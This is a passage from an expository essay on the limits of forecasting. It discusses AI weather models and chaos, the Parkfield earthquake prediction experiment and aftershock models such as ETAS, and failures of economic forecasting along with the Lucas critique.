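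They did this for 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020, fitting each to the following two weeks of weather. The mean squared error at ten days fell by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in every case. They also fitted 61 of the forecasts to 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. For these, the anomaly correlation stayed above 60 percent for 27.5 days and remained statistically distinguishable from that of ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

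Nobody could have issued these forecasts in advance, because finding each starting state required knowing the weather that followed. Most of the gain was also specific to each case. When Vonich and Hakim averaged all 732 corrections and added the average to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 or 2 percent.

They claim to have shown that some starting states allow skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks. They argue that no starting state should do this if Lorenz were right about the atmosphere, so errors in small features may have only a weak effect on large ones. They have some evidence that the corrections are more than a numerical trick. The corrections were about as large as the errors in ordinary estimates of the atmosphere. On average they strengthened the tropical circulation, which other evidence suggests is too weak in the standard reconstruction. Each starting state also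 contained only about 1.6 percent as many numbers as the month of weather it had to reproduce, so the fitting could not simply have stored that month's weather in the starting state.

But small changes to a chaotic system can alter what happens later, so the adjustments could have offset GraphCast's own errors as well as corrected the starting state. To separate the two effects, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a Huawei network with a different design. At four days, when Pangu-Weather benefited most, its error fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Part of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather can use only one of the two moments in GraphCast's starting state and works on a finer grid. Even so, the gap suggests that much of the improvement came from offsetting GraphCast's errors rather than from correcting the starting state, as Vonich and Hakim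 partly accept.

### Why a less realistic model can forecast better

The way AI models handle small errors raises a further doubt about the thirty-day result. Hassanzadeh and colleagues began with a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a miniature atmosphere, in which 8 slow variables stand for large weather systems and 256 fast ones for small-scale processes. Because they could calculate the system's true behavior exactly, they could control how much of it they included in the training data. They trained some networks on only the slow variables at widely spaced times, and others of identical design on all the variables at every time step.

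The networks with complete data behaved like the real system. Tiny errors grew explosively, and attempts to run the system backwards failed, as expected from the physics. Yet these networks forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than the networks with the coarsest data, whose errors grew about eight times more slowly. A network without data on the fast variables can still learn their average effect on the slow ones, but it has no fast variables in which errors can grow.

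A further test used Pangu-Weather, which comes as four networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasts from the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the one-hour network. But small errors grew in the one-hour network much as they do in a physics-based model, while the 24-hour network showed no butterfly effect.

This second experiment is harder to interpret. A nine-day forecast takes nine steps with the 24-hour network and 216 with the one-hour network, so part of the loss may come from mistakes that accumulate with each step. Kieu also found, in a much simpler network, that a single large step forecasts better than many small ones, but that result fits either explanation. The one-hour network also develops unphysical behaviour near the poles, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its error growth is the real butterfly effect.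 The miniature atmosphere gives better evidence because the content of the data made the difference there, even between networks with the same time step.

GraphCast is one of the coarse models. The version that Vonich and Hakim used takes six-hour steps on a grid with points about 100 km apart. In their own test, small differences between GraphCast forecasts doubled about once a day, without the rapid early growth in small features that Lorenz's argument depends on. They were therefore looking for long forecasts in a model that lacks the process supposed to prevent them. They suggest that the real atmosphere may lack it too. But in the miniature atmosphere, small-scale errors did control the growth of large-scale ones, and a network with coarse data forecast well without reproducing this effect. A coarse network's failure to show the butterfly effect is therefore poor evidence that the atmosphere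 lacks it.

The thirty-day forecasts are still some evidence about real weather, because Vonich and Hakim scored them against the weather of 2020 rather than GraphCast's own simulations. They show that a coarse model can stay close to the real large-scale flow for about a month if someone who knows the outcome chooses its starting conditions. They don't change the estimates of how far ahead a forecaster with better instruments could predict, which remain two to three weeks.

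The agronomist's true model of wheat yields needed only more data to beat the shorter one. In the miniature atmosphere, however, more complete data made the forecasts worse, because the added detail, though real, let errors grow. Adding physics can still improve forecasts. When Moldovan and colleagues altered AIFS so that it could no longer predict negative rainfall, or more convective rain than total rain, its rain forecasts improved substantially. Such rules exclude impossible outcomes without adding detail in which errors can grow.

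### Averages beyond the limit

Scientists can project the climate of 2080 even though nobody can forecast next month's weather, because chaos only destroys information about which possible state the atmosphere will be in at a given time. The range of possible states, and how often each occurs, depends on things such as sunlight, ocean temperatures and greenhouse gases. A forecaster in January can be confident that July will be warmer, even though she can't predict the weather on 14 July.

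Averaging removes much of the unpredictable variation in weather. Suppose daily summer temperatures in a city vary around their mean with a standard deviation of 4 degrees, and each summer contains about ten independent spells of weather. An average over 30 summers then covers about 300 spells, and chance moves it by only about 4/√300, or 0.23 degrees. A warming of two degrees would stand out, although slow natural changes in the oceans make the real margin of error wider. The economist Friedrich Hayek would have called a forecast of such an average a pattern prediction, because it describes the kind of weather to expect but not its particulars.

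Seasonal forecasts lie in between, because the ocean changes slowly enough for its current state to help predict conditions months ahead. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's model predicted the Pacific's shift in 2024 from El Niño, its warm phase, towards La Niña, its cool phase. Such forecasts are weaker when the Pacific is near its average state, and ECMWF describes forecasting even the third and fourth weeks ahead as very challenging.

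Error growth doesn't limit climate projections, but they still have to meet the other requirements. Someone has to assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and the model has to respond correctly to conditions that no instrument has recorded. Beucler and colleagues think it isn't feasible to learn that response from observations alone, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite idealized cases in which networks that lacked some of a system's variables failed to reproduce it. Leaving out real processes may therefore improve a forecast for next week but make a projection for 2080 unreliable.

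## Earthquakes: a mature theory whose present state cannot be measured

Weather forecasters can measure the current state of the atmosphere before calculating how it will change. Seismologists understand what loads a fault and why it slips, and they know roughly how fast the load builds. But earthquakes start kilometres underground, where nobody can measure how close the rock is to failing.

### From moving plates to an average interval

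The Earth's outer shell consists of plates that move a few centimetres a year. Where two plates meet, friction can hold their edges together while the rest of each plate keeps moving. The rock near the fault bends, and stress builds until it overcomes the friction. The two sides then slip past each other within seconds, which shakes the ground.

This explains why most earthquakes happen near plate boundaries, and why some stretches of a boundary have larger ones than others. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, describe how the San Andreas fault changes along its length. North-west of Parkfield, the two sides creep past each other, so little stress builds up, and no earthquake of magnitude 6 or more is known there. To the south-east the fault is locked. It has very few small earthquakes, but it slipped several metres in the great earthquake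 of 1857. Parkfield lies between these two sections and has moderate earthquakes.

The theory also gives an average recurrence time. If stress builds up at a constant rate and every earthquake releases the same amount, the average interval is the slip in each earthquake divided by the yearly slip that the plates build up. Bakun and Lindh put these at 60 cm and 2.8 cm for Parkfield:

60 ÷ 2.8 = 21.4 years.

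Both figures rest on measurements of ground movement, not on the dates of past earthquakes, yet the actual intervals averaged 21.9 years.

The same arithmetic predicts dates poorly. Just south-east of Parkfield, the fault slipped about 3.5 metres in 1857. At 3.5 cm a year, the plates would have moved that far again in about 100 years, but when Bakun and Lindh wrote, 128 years had passed without another great earthquake there.

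### Why the average does not give a date

To predict when an earthquake will happen, rather than how often earthquakes happen on average, a seismologist would need to know the stress on each part of the fault today and how much stress each part can bear. According to the geophysicist Tkalčić in *Parkfield, San Andreas, and the quest for a 'crystal ball'*, seismologists do not know how deep a fault goes, whether its surface is smooth or rough, where it touches other faults, or how strong and porous the rock is. They can measure how the ground deforms at the surface but do not know precisely how that relates to stress at depth.

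Even a good estimate of the average stress might not be enough, because large earthquakes start as small ones and most small ones stop. In June 1934 a magnitude 5.0 shock began about 3 km from the place where Parkfield's larger earthquakes start, and ruptured towards it. A magnitude 6 earthquake followed 55 hours later, and Bakun and Lindh think the first shock may have triggered it. In September 1975 a magnitude 4.9 shock began 5 km from the same place and also ruptured towards it, but stopped nearby. The next magnitude 6 earthquake came 29 years later. Bakun and Lindh could not identify the conditions that made 1934 different.

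### The Parkfield experiment

Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck Parkfield in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. Bakun and Lindh noticed that the pattern becomes very regular if the 1934 earthquake came a decade early, since the 44 years from 1922 to 1966 are twice the average interval. They left out 1934, fitted a straight line to the other five dates, and predicted the next earthquake for January 1988, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.2 years either way. They therefore expected it before 1993.

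In an endnote they warned that an interval calculated from five dates means very little. They also cited another analysis that put the chance of an earthquake by spring 1993 at 67 percent. If earthquakes struck at random at the same average rate, the chance would have been

1 − e^(−8.2/21.9) = 31 percent,

where 8.2 is the number of years remaining. Later accounts mostly repeat the 95 percent.

The US Geological Survey made Parkfield the centre of its prediction research. Earlier earthquakes there gave reason to expect a warning. In 1934 and 1966, almost identical magnitude 5.1 foreshocks came 17 minutes before the main earthquake. In 1966, people had also found fresh cracks in the ground twelve days before the earthquake, and an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken nine hours before it. Scientists installed lasers that could detect a change of about a millimetre over several kilometres,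 strainmeters in boreholes, wires across the fault to record creep, and sensors in wells. Computers located nearby earthquakes within minutes and paged the scientists on duty. *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?* (Scholz 1997) describes rules, agreed in advance, that matched combinations of signals to levels of alert.

The window closed without an earthquake. The chance of that was 33 percent under the 67 percent forecast and 69 percent if earthquakes came at random, so the outcome favoured the random account by only about two to one. It was much stronger evidence against the 95 percent figure, taken literally.

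A magnitude 6.0 earthquake finally struck on 28 September 2004. It broke the expected section of the fault, which was surrounded by instruments. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the instruments had recorded nothing statistically unusual beforehand. This time there was no magnitude 5 foreshock. The rupture probably started in a patch less than 30 metres across, which released less energy than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake would. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable.

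The earthquake also contradicted the simple models of recurrence. Bakun and Lindh's model assumed that the fault must fail once stress reaches a fixed limit, which allows early earthquakes but no late ones. Other seismologists had assumed that the slip in an earthquake depends on how long the fault has been loading. On that assumption, 38 years of loading at 2.8 cm a year should have produced about 107 cm of slip and a larger earthquake than the previous ones. An earthquake at nearby Coalinga in 1983 may have reduced the stress at Parkfield and delayed the earthquake there, but only by a few years. Nobody had measured the stress on the fault or its strength, so nobody could tell which assumption had failed.

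There may never have been much of a pattern. If earthquakes struck Parkfield at random once every 21.9 years on average, about 17 percent of the gaps would last 38 years or more. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan (2006) argue that the 2004 earthquake was to be expected under a simple null hypothesis, and that the apparent regularity rests on selected data. In *Microseismicity data forecast rupture area*, Schorlemmer and Wiemer (2005) claim that the sizes of tiny earthquakes over the preceding decades allowed an accurate forecast of which area would break. They published this claim after the earthquake, and it concerns the earthquake's location rather than its timing.

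### The dispute over precursors

When the earthquake predicted for Parkfield had still not happened, Geller, Jackson and colleagues (1997) argued in *Earthquakes cannot be predicted* that the search for a way to predict earthquakes was a mistake. They required a prediction to be reliable enough to justify the cost of acting on it. They held that the Earth's crust is always in a critical state, in which any small earthquake might cascade into a large one. Whether a small earthquake grows depends on fine details throughout a large volume of rock. Nobody can measure those details, and no theory exists for turning them into a prediction.

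They also attacked the evidence for precursors. Scientists had claimed thousands of these, from changes in well water to animal behaviour, nearly always after the earthquake. A group of prediction researchers invited nominations for precursors that met basic standards, such as a clear definition of the anomaly and detection at more than one station. They received 31, and none fully met the standards. The most famous success was the evacuation of Haicheng, in China, before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake in 1975. Geller and colleagues point out that people had felt many small shocks for more than a day and may have left of their own accord. Nobody predicted the earthquake at Tangshan a year later, which killed at least 240,000 people.

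In the same month Scholz, a seismologist at Columbia University, argued the opposite. He had no doubt that many earthquakes have precursors, but thought it was an open question whether they could be used for prediction. In his opinion seismologists had barely looked. They had tested his own theory of precursors half-heartedly on a few moderate earthquakes and then dropped it. Before the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake in California, they had debated installing instruments in the area but had not done so. The 2004 earthquake weakened this complaint, because Parkfield had the instruments and they recorded no warning, though one moderate earthquake cannot show whether larger ones give any.

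Geller and colleagues' physical argument is also less conclusive than their title. Their evidence for a critical state is that the numbers of small and large earthquakes follow one smooth curve. That curve pools earthquakes from many places and years, so it does not show that every small earthquake has the same chance of growing. Laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt that they do, since slip always speeds up shortly before the rock breaks. This acceleration lasts about a microsecond in the laboratory, but in theory it could last much longer on an uneven natural fault.

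Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet claimed in 2023 to have found this acceleration in GPS records. They collected 3,026 records from the 48 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated how the ground would move if the fault had begun to slip slowly, and multiplied this expected movement by the movement recorded every five minutes. The product is positive when the ground moves in the expected direction. They gave noisy stations less weight and added up the products at each time step. The total rose during the two hours before the earthquakes.

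The geologists Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard repeated the calculation after removing errors that many stations in a network share, and the rise disappeared. Their analysis was not peer reviewed, according to Temblor's *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*, but Bletery and Nocquet (2024) confirmed the result in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*. They also found that the signal became much weaker without the three earthquakes that contributed most to the total, although these were also the best recorded.

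To defend their claim, they added an artificial slip signal to real GPS noise and showed that the correction could erase that signal too. They put the chance of shared noise producing the original rise at well below 1 percent. The disappearance of the original signal therefore does not disprove the claim, but it still counts against it, because the correction usually made the artificial signal clearer when they used noise from other periods.

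Bletery and Nocquet accept that they have not proved the slip exists, and that current instruments could not detect it before an individual earthquake. An alarm would also work only if the slip were rare at other times, but seismologists routinely observe slow slip with no large earthquake after it.

### Decades, shaking and aftershocks

Seismologists can forecast earthquakes over decades, at least on fast-moving faults. Scholz explains that large earthquakes recur about every century on the San Andreas, so a city can use a probability for the next few decades to decide which buildings to strengthen first. The faults behind the 1995 Kobe earthquake in Japan and the 1994 Northridge earthquake in California move so slowly that thousands of years can separate their earthquakes. In 1981, Japanese geologists listed the Kobe fault as one of twelve to watch, but they could not have narrowed the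 date of the earthquake to a useful range.

Such forecasts are hard to score. Scholz counts the forecast of the Loma Prieta earthquake as a success, because several seismologists had named that stretch of fault in advance. Geller and colleagues cite a statistical analysis as strong evidence against this claim. They prefer estimates that cover a whole region and a period of 30 to 100 years. Seismologists can also calculate how the ground and some buildings would shake if a given earthquake occurred. Engineers can use such a projection to design a building without knowing when an earthquake will happen.

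Regional estimates depend on the Gutenberg–Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes N of at least magnitude M to the magnitude:

log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here a measures how active the region is, and b is usually close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. A region that averages ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more each year should average about one of magnitude 6 or more each year, and one of magnitude 7 or more each decade.

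Forecasts for the next few days depend on the Omori–Utsu law for aftershocks. If t is the time since the main earthquake, the rate of aftershocks is

n(t) = K ÷ (t + c)^p

where K sets how many there are, c is a short delay, and p is usually near 1. When p is exactly 1, the expected number between times t₁ and t₂ is K × ln[(t₂ + c)/(t₁ + c)].

Suppose a magnitude 7 earthquake has just struck, c is 0.05 days, and K is 0.1 for aftershocks of magnitude 6 or more. The expected number of these aftershocks in the first week is 0.1 × ln(7.05/0.05), or 0.49. If aftershocks occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.49), or about 39 percent. By the Gutenberg–Richter law, K is ten times larger for aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more and ten times smaller for those of magnitude 7 or more.

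| Chance of at least one aftershock | First 7 days | 7 days starting after day 1 | 7 days starting after day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 5 or more | 99% | 87% | 19% |
| Magnitude 6 or more | 39% | 18% | 2% |
| Magnitude 7 or more | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |

The values of K and c are illustrative, but the bottom-left figure matches the US Geological Survey's estimate of a 5 percent chance of a larger earthquake within a week.

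In a region that averages one magnitude 6 earthquake every 20 years, the chance of one in an ordinary week is only about 0.1 percent, so 39 percent is far higher. But the calculation can start only after the magnitude 7 earthquake has happened.

It also leaves out the aftershocks of aftershocks. The Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model includes them by letting every earthquake trigger others:

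rate at time t = μ + Σ K × 10^(α(mᵢ − M₀)) ÷ (t − tᵢ + c)^p

The sum runs over all past earthquakes i, with times tᵢ and magnitudes mᵢ. M₀ is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, α sets how many more aftershocks a large earthquake triggers than a small one, and μ is the background rate of earthquakes not triggered by earlier ones. Fuller versions of the model include location. Forecasters simulate thousands of possible sequences and count how many contain a damaging earthquake.

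Seismologists fitted both laws in ETAS to observations rather than deriving them from friction or stress. The model needs only a list of past earthquakes, so they can use it even though they don't know the stress on the fault.

### Testing ETAS against physics and neural networks

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability, an international group, runs common tests of earthquake forecasts. In some of these, called prospective tests, modellers submit their forecasts before the earthquakes happen, so they cannot adjust them to fit. *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) reports that ETAS has done consistently well in both prospective and retrospective tests, and that agencies in California, New Zealand, Italy, Japan and Switzerland have adopted it.

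It has done so despite known errors. In ETAS, an earthquake can only make others more likely, but a real one can also relieve stress on a nearby fault. The usual version also spreads aftershocks evenly in all directions, although real ones tend to line up along faults. Stress-based models can represent these effects by calculating how slip on one fault changes the stress on its neighbours, then using a law of friction to convert that change into a new rate of earthquakes. Researchers have tested such models on earthquakes including those around Canterbury, New Zealand, in 2010–2012, but ETAS remains the standard that new models have to beat. Stress-based models are handicapped partly because they calculate only changes in stress, and the stress before the earthquake is unknown.

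Neural networks might find patterns that ETAS leaves out. Some early reports of success came from a weak test on Japanese data, which excluded the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier and let the networks train on periods after those they had to forecast. Stockman and colleagues compared five networks with ETAS on Californian earthquakes, fitting the models to earlier years and testing them on later ones. None outperformed ETAS overall. Some matched or slightly beat it on timing, mainly in quiet periods, but they did worst during large sequences, when forecasts matter most.

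Two of the five networks could simulate whole days of earthquakes, so Stockman and colleagues checked whether the actual number each day fell within the range the simulations made likely. A well-calibrated model should pass on about 95 percent of days. For California as a whole, ETAS passed on 95.8 percent and the two networks on 86 to 87 percent. Unlike ETAS, none of the five networks took the magnitudes of past earthquakes into account, which put them at a disadvantage. All the models, including ETAS, performed poorly on the days with the most earthquakes.

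Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, found a similar weakness in forecasts for the mountains of Central Asia. He divided the region into cells and looked for weeks in which a cell had at least three earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. A version of ETAS that treated the earthquakes within a week as independent predicted 0.72 such cases in the test period, but there were six. Adding one parameter that let the counts vary more widely raised the expected number to 4.45. Alim's neural network had no significant advantage over a simple linear model, and its small lead came from one week in one cell. In a further test on earthquakes from 2024 to September 2026, with models fitted only to earlier data, forecasts without the extra spread again understated the chance of a busy week.

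Networks have done better when they start from the established laws. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a neural network quantities calculated from ETAS and the Gutenberg–Richter law, and tested it on the earthquakes that struck central Italy in 2016 and 2017. When the network could also use the record of very small earthquakes, it generally forecast the timing of larger ones better than ETAS did, giving a higher likelihood to between 55 and 58 percent of them. Most of this advantage disappeared when they removed the small earthquakes from the data.

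The record of past earthquakes helped the network forecast when the next one would come, but did not consistently help it forecast magnitudes better than the Gutenberg–Richter law. This would be expected if, as Geller and colleagues argued, how a small earthquake grows depends on details of the rock that no catalogue contains.

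## The economy: when people respond to policies and forecasts

Economic forecasts reach the people whose hiring, spending and pricing they describe, and governments and central banks act on them, whereas a geological fault is unaffected by what seismologists publish about it. Economists have detailed theories of how people respond to prices, taxes and interest rates, but these theories have not made them good at forecasting recessions.

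### Recessions missed and imagined

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell, which gave 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years. For each country, they checked whether the average private forecast was for output to fall.

| When forecasters made the forecast | Recessions missed, of 153 | False alarms, of 1,153 other years | Total wrong |
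|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 148 | 8 | 156 |
| October of the year before | 139 | 18 | 157 |
| April of the same year | 69 | 27 | 96 |
| October of the same year | 35 | 33 | 68 |

Someone who forecast growth every time would have been wrong 153 times, slightly less often than the forecasts made in the year before. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) did no better than private forecasters. Its April forecasts for the following year missed 147 of the recessions.

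The table makes forecasters look a little worse than they were, because a forecaster who sees a 30 percent chance of recession will usually still give growth as her central forecast. It shows that forecasters rarely thought a recession was the more likely outcome, but some may still have seen the danger. The average growth forecast for a recession year began to fall around the middle of the year before, but it fell too slowly. In April of the year before, these forecasts were too high by an average of 5.9 percentage points.

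In *There will be growth in the spring*, Ahir and Loungani (2014) found that forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009 by the previous September. They offer three kinds of explanation. Forecasters may lack the information or the models to see a recession coming. A false alarm may hurt their reputation more than a correct warning helps it. Forecasters may also revise their views too slowly.

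An and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, because forecasters also miss booms, which a fear of raising false alarms about recessions would not explain. The steady run of small revisions in one direction also fits the third. But Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found that IMF forecasts for over 150 countries tend to overreact to news, though less when the news is bad, so forecasters are not simply slow to respond.

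In 2022 many forecasters made the opposite mistake. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was raising interest rates quickly to bring down inflation, and economists expected this to cause a recession, as it had in the 1970s. Axios' *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy* (2023) reports that in October 2022 Bloomberg Economics put the chance of a US recession within twelve months at 100 percent. Fortune (2023) reports that 70 percent of economists in a Bloomberg poll that December expected a recession. None came, so the 100 percent forecast received the worst possible Brier score.

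The term spread, the best-known statistical indicator of recessions, failed too. It is the interest rate on long-term government debt minus the rate on short-term debt, and a recession has usually followed when it turns negative. In 2022 it fell well below zero, but no recession came. In Econbrowser's *The Term Spread and the Case of the Missing 2024 Recession* (2026), Chinn and Ferrara report that the spread predicted recessions accurately in the United States, Canada and Germany before 2020 and less accurately since. Adding the share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt removes the false signal for 2024 in the US and Germany. Debt servicing may be the cause the indicator left out, but they chose it after they knew the outcome.

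### Inflation after 2021

Until the pandemic, central banks forecast inflation well. The typical error in the Bank of England's one-year-ahead forecasts rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25, according to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4 percent. Inflation reached 10.8 percent in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. When the Bank's staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, the error fell by about half.

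The rise in energy prices came from outside the system, like the open drain in the bath, and no model of British wages and prices could have predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But people's responses to the price rise were part of the system, and forecasters misjudged those too. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's fiscal watchdog, concludes in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) that it had been roughly right about the direct effect of energy on prices. But it had underestimated what came next, when workers in a tight labour market won higher wages and inflation persisted.

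In *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) attribute the Bank's errors to slow reactions as well as unpredictable shocks. The Bank's forecasts were too low several times in a row, by growing amounts. The paper shows that a forecaster could have used those errors to estimate how the trend had changed.

Forecasts improved again in calmer conditions. The European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) reports that the bank's inflation projections for 2025 stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the outcome. Then war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, and ECB staff expected the error in the one-year-ahead projection for the second quarter of 2026 to be 1.5 percentage points.

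### Why a policy can change the relation it relies on

In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. They relied on the Phillips curve, a pattern in past data: unemployment had been low when inflation was high. Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) explained why such a pattern may not hold when a government tries to use it.

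Suppose that unemployment depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Employers hire more when prices rise unexpectedly, because they mistake some of the general rise for extra demand for their own goods. If inflation is what they expected, they don't make this mistake, and unemployment stays at 5 percent.

Now suppose that inflation has moved around an average of 2 percent for twenty years, and that people expect 2 percent. An economist who knows nothing about expectations will fit the line

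unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits well, and nothing in the data warns her that the 6 contains people's expectations, since it is 5 + 0.5 × 2. A government reads off the line that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent, and it lets inflation rise. At first this works. But people come to expect 6 percent, and unemployment returns to 5. The fitted line has become

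unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation,

and the government has 6 percent inflation with nothing to show for it.

The slope can change too. A baker who sees the price of bread rise unexpectedly has to guess how much of the rise is general inflation and how much is extra demand for bread. If surprises in general inflation have variance σ² and movements in the relative price of bread have variance τ², her best guess attributes to bread the share

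τ² ÷ (σ² + τ²).

With σ² at 1 and τ² at 4, she attributes 80 percent of the surprise to bread and bakes much more. If policy makes inflation so erratic that σ² rises to 12, the share falls to 25 percent. Each surprise therefore has less effect the more a government tries to surprise people, and a line whose slope was 0.5 before would now have a slope of about 0.16.

Economists had tried to test for a lasting trade-off by including past inflation in their equations. Lucas showed that this test could mislead them even when no lasting trade-off existed. Suppose people have learned that inflation is partly persistent, and so expect 1 percent plus half of last year's rate. Substituting this into the first equation gives

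unemployment = 5.5 − 0.5 × inflation + 0.25 × last year's inflation.

If inflation stays at 6 percent for good, this equation predicts 4 percent unemployment. But people would eventually notice and expect 6 percent inflation, and unemployment would then be 5 percent.

Lucas's general conclusion, now called the Lucas critique, is that an economic model summarises decisions people made under the old policy, and people will decide differently under a new one. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, calls the Phillips curve the classic example. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made a related observation, now called Goodhart's law, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit because its growth has tracked inflation, banks and their customers can move money into other kinds, and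 the restricted deposits then stop tracking inflation. This can happen without any change in people's expectations, because they only have to find a way round the rule.

### Forecasting well without knowing what a policy would do

Lucas thought that the economic models of his day forecast the next few quarters well and would improve. But he complained that economists took this success as evidence that the same models could evaluate policies.

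Short-term forecasts can succeed because forecasters keep correcting their equations. When an equation's predictions miss in the same direction several times, forecasters shift its constant by the average error. In the example, a forecaster who used the old line would predict 3 percent unemployment, see 5, and add 2 to the constant. Her next forecast would be right if inflation stayed at 6 percent, but she still wouldn't know why the line had moved or how 10 percent inflation would affect unemployment. Castle and colleagues think the Bank of England should have made roughly this correction sooner.

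Such corrections help little over long periods. Suppose the constant drifts at random, with a typical step of 0.3 points a year. The drift adds a tolerable error of about 0.3 points to a forecast for next year. Over 25 years, the typical error from drift is 0.3 × √25, or 1.5 points, and it grows without limit as the period lengthens. A good record of one-year forecasts is therefore no evidence that 25-year forecasts will be accurate.

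Theory can sometimes predict a response that an equation fitted to past data misses. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Economists had estimated its effect as if firms expected it to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy equipment now rather than later. Using the economists' figures for interest and depreciation, Lucas calculated that a credit that was usually brief could raise investment about seven times as much as the standard method implied. This calculation requires firms and economists to know the government's rule for granting credits. When a government improvises, Lucas argued, firms cannot work out what it will do, so no model can forecast their response.

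Many economists responded by building models from the choices of households and firms, hoping that people's goals would stay the same when policies changed. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, pointed out that this was a hypothesis few people had tested. Policy changes might be too small to affect behaviour, or people might keep forming expectations by the same rule of thumb. A model built from choices could also describe those choices wrongly.

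One study used US data from 1966 to 1997 to compare equations that assume people look ahead with equations that use only past values. The backward-looking equations accounted for 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent of that in output. The forward-looking ones accounted for essentially none, although this measure does not quite suit the method used to estimate them. Some forward-looking models also seemed less stable when the Federal Reserve changed its policy. These results show that basing a model on people's choices is not enough to make it hold when policy changes. They don't refute Lucas, whose argument concerns policies that the data may not contain.

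### Do structural models forecast better?

The standard models of this kind are dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which calculate how households and firms that plan ahead would respond to random shocks. The Bank of England uses one called COMPASS. An evaluation of COMPASS compares the Bank's published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with those COMPASS would have produced without staff judgement, and with those of two statistical models. One is an autoregression, which predicts each quantity from its own past, and the other is a Bayesian vector autoregression, which uses the past relationships between 20 quantities. The figures below are each model's typical error divided by the Bank's, so lower is better.

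| Forecast | Autoregression | Vector autoregression | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Output growth, 1 year ahead | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Output growth, 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, 1 year ahead | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wage growth, 2 years ahead | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

COMPASS did a little better than the autoregression on inflation, about the same on output and much worse on wages a year ahead. The comparison probably makes COMPASS look better than it is, because the Bank used a 2025 version, whose designers had improved its treatment of energy after seeing the energy shock. COMPASS also received the Bank's assumptions about energy prices and interest rates, which the autoregression did not. The Bank relies on statistical models for the current quarter and the one before, because they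 tend to be more accurate at short range.

Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak reached a similar conclusion using American data in *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?* (2010). The DSGE model they tested forecast inflation and growth about as well as a statistical model and the Federal Reserve's staff, but none of the three forecast them well. The forecasts covered a stable period, and Edge and Gürkaynak suggested that when a central bank keeps inflation steady, there is little left for anyone to predict.

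In the most famous comparison, Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff's *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies* (1983) tested the leading theories of exchange rates against the "same as last time" baseline, which economists call a random walk. They forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the yen and the pound, up to a year ahead. The theories explain exchange rates by variables such as money supplies, incomes and interest rates. Meese and Rogoff gave the models the values these variables later took, which no real forecaster could have known, but the models still failed to beat the random walk.

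A correct model can forecast less accurately than a simple rule because of errors in estimating its parameters, as with the agronomist's wheat yields. But economists had fitted these models to a short period in which governments changed their policies more than once, so the relationships between economic variables may also have changed.

### Forecasts that affect their own accuracy

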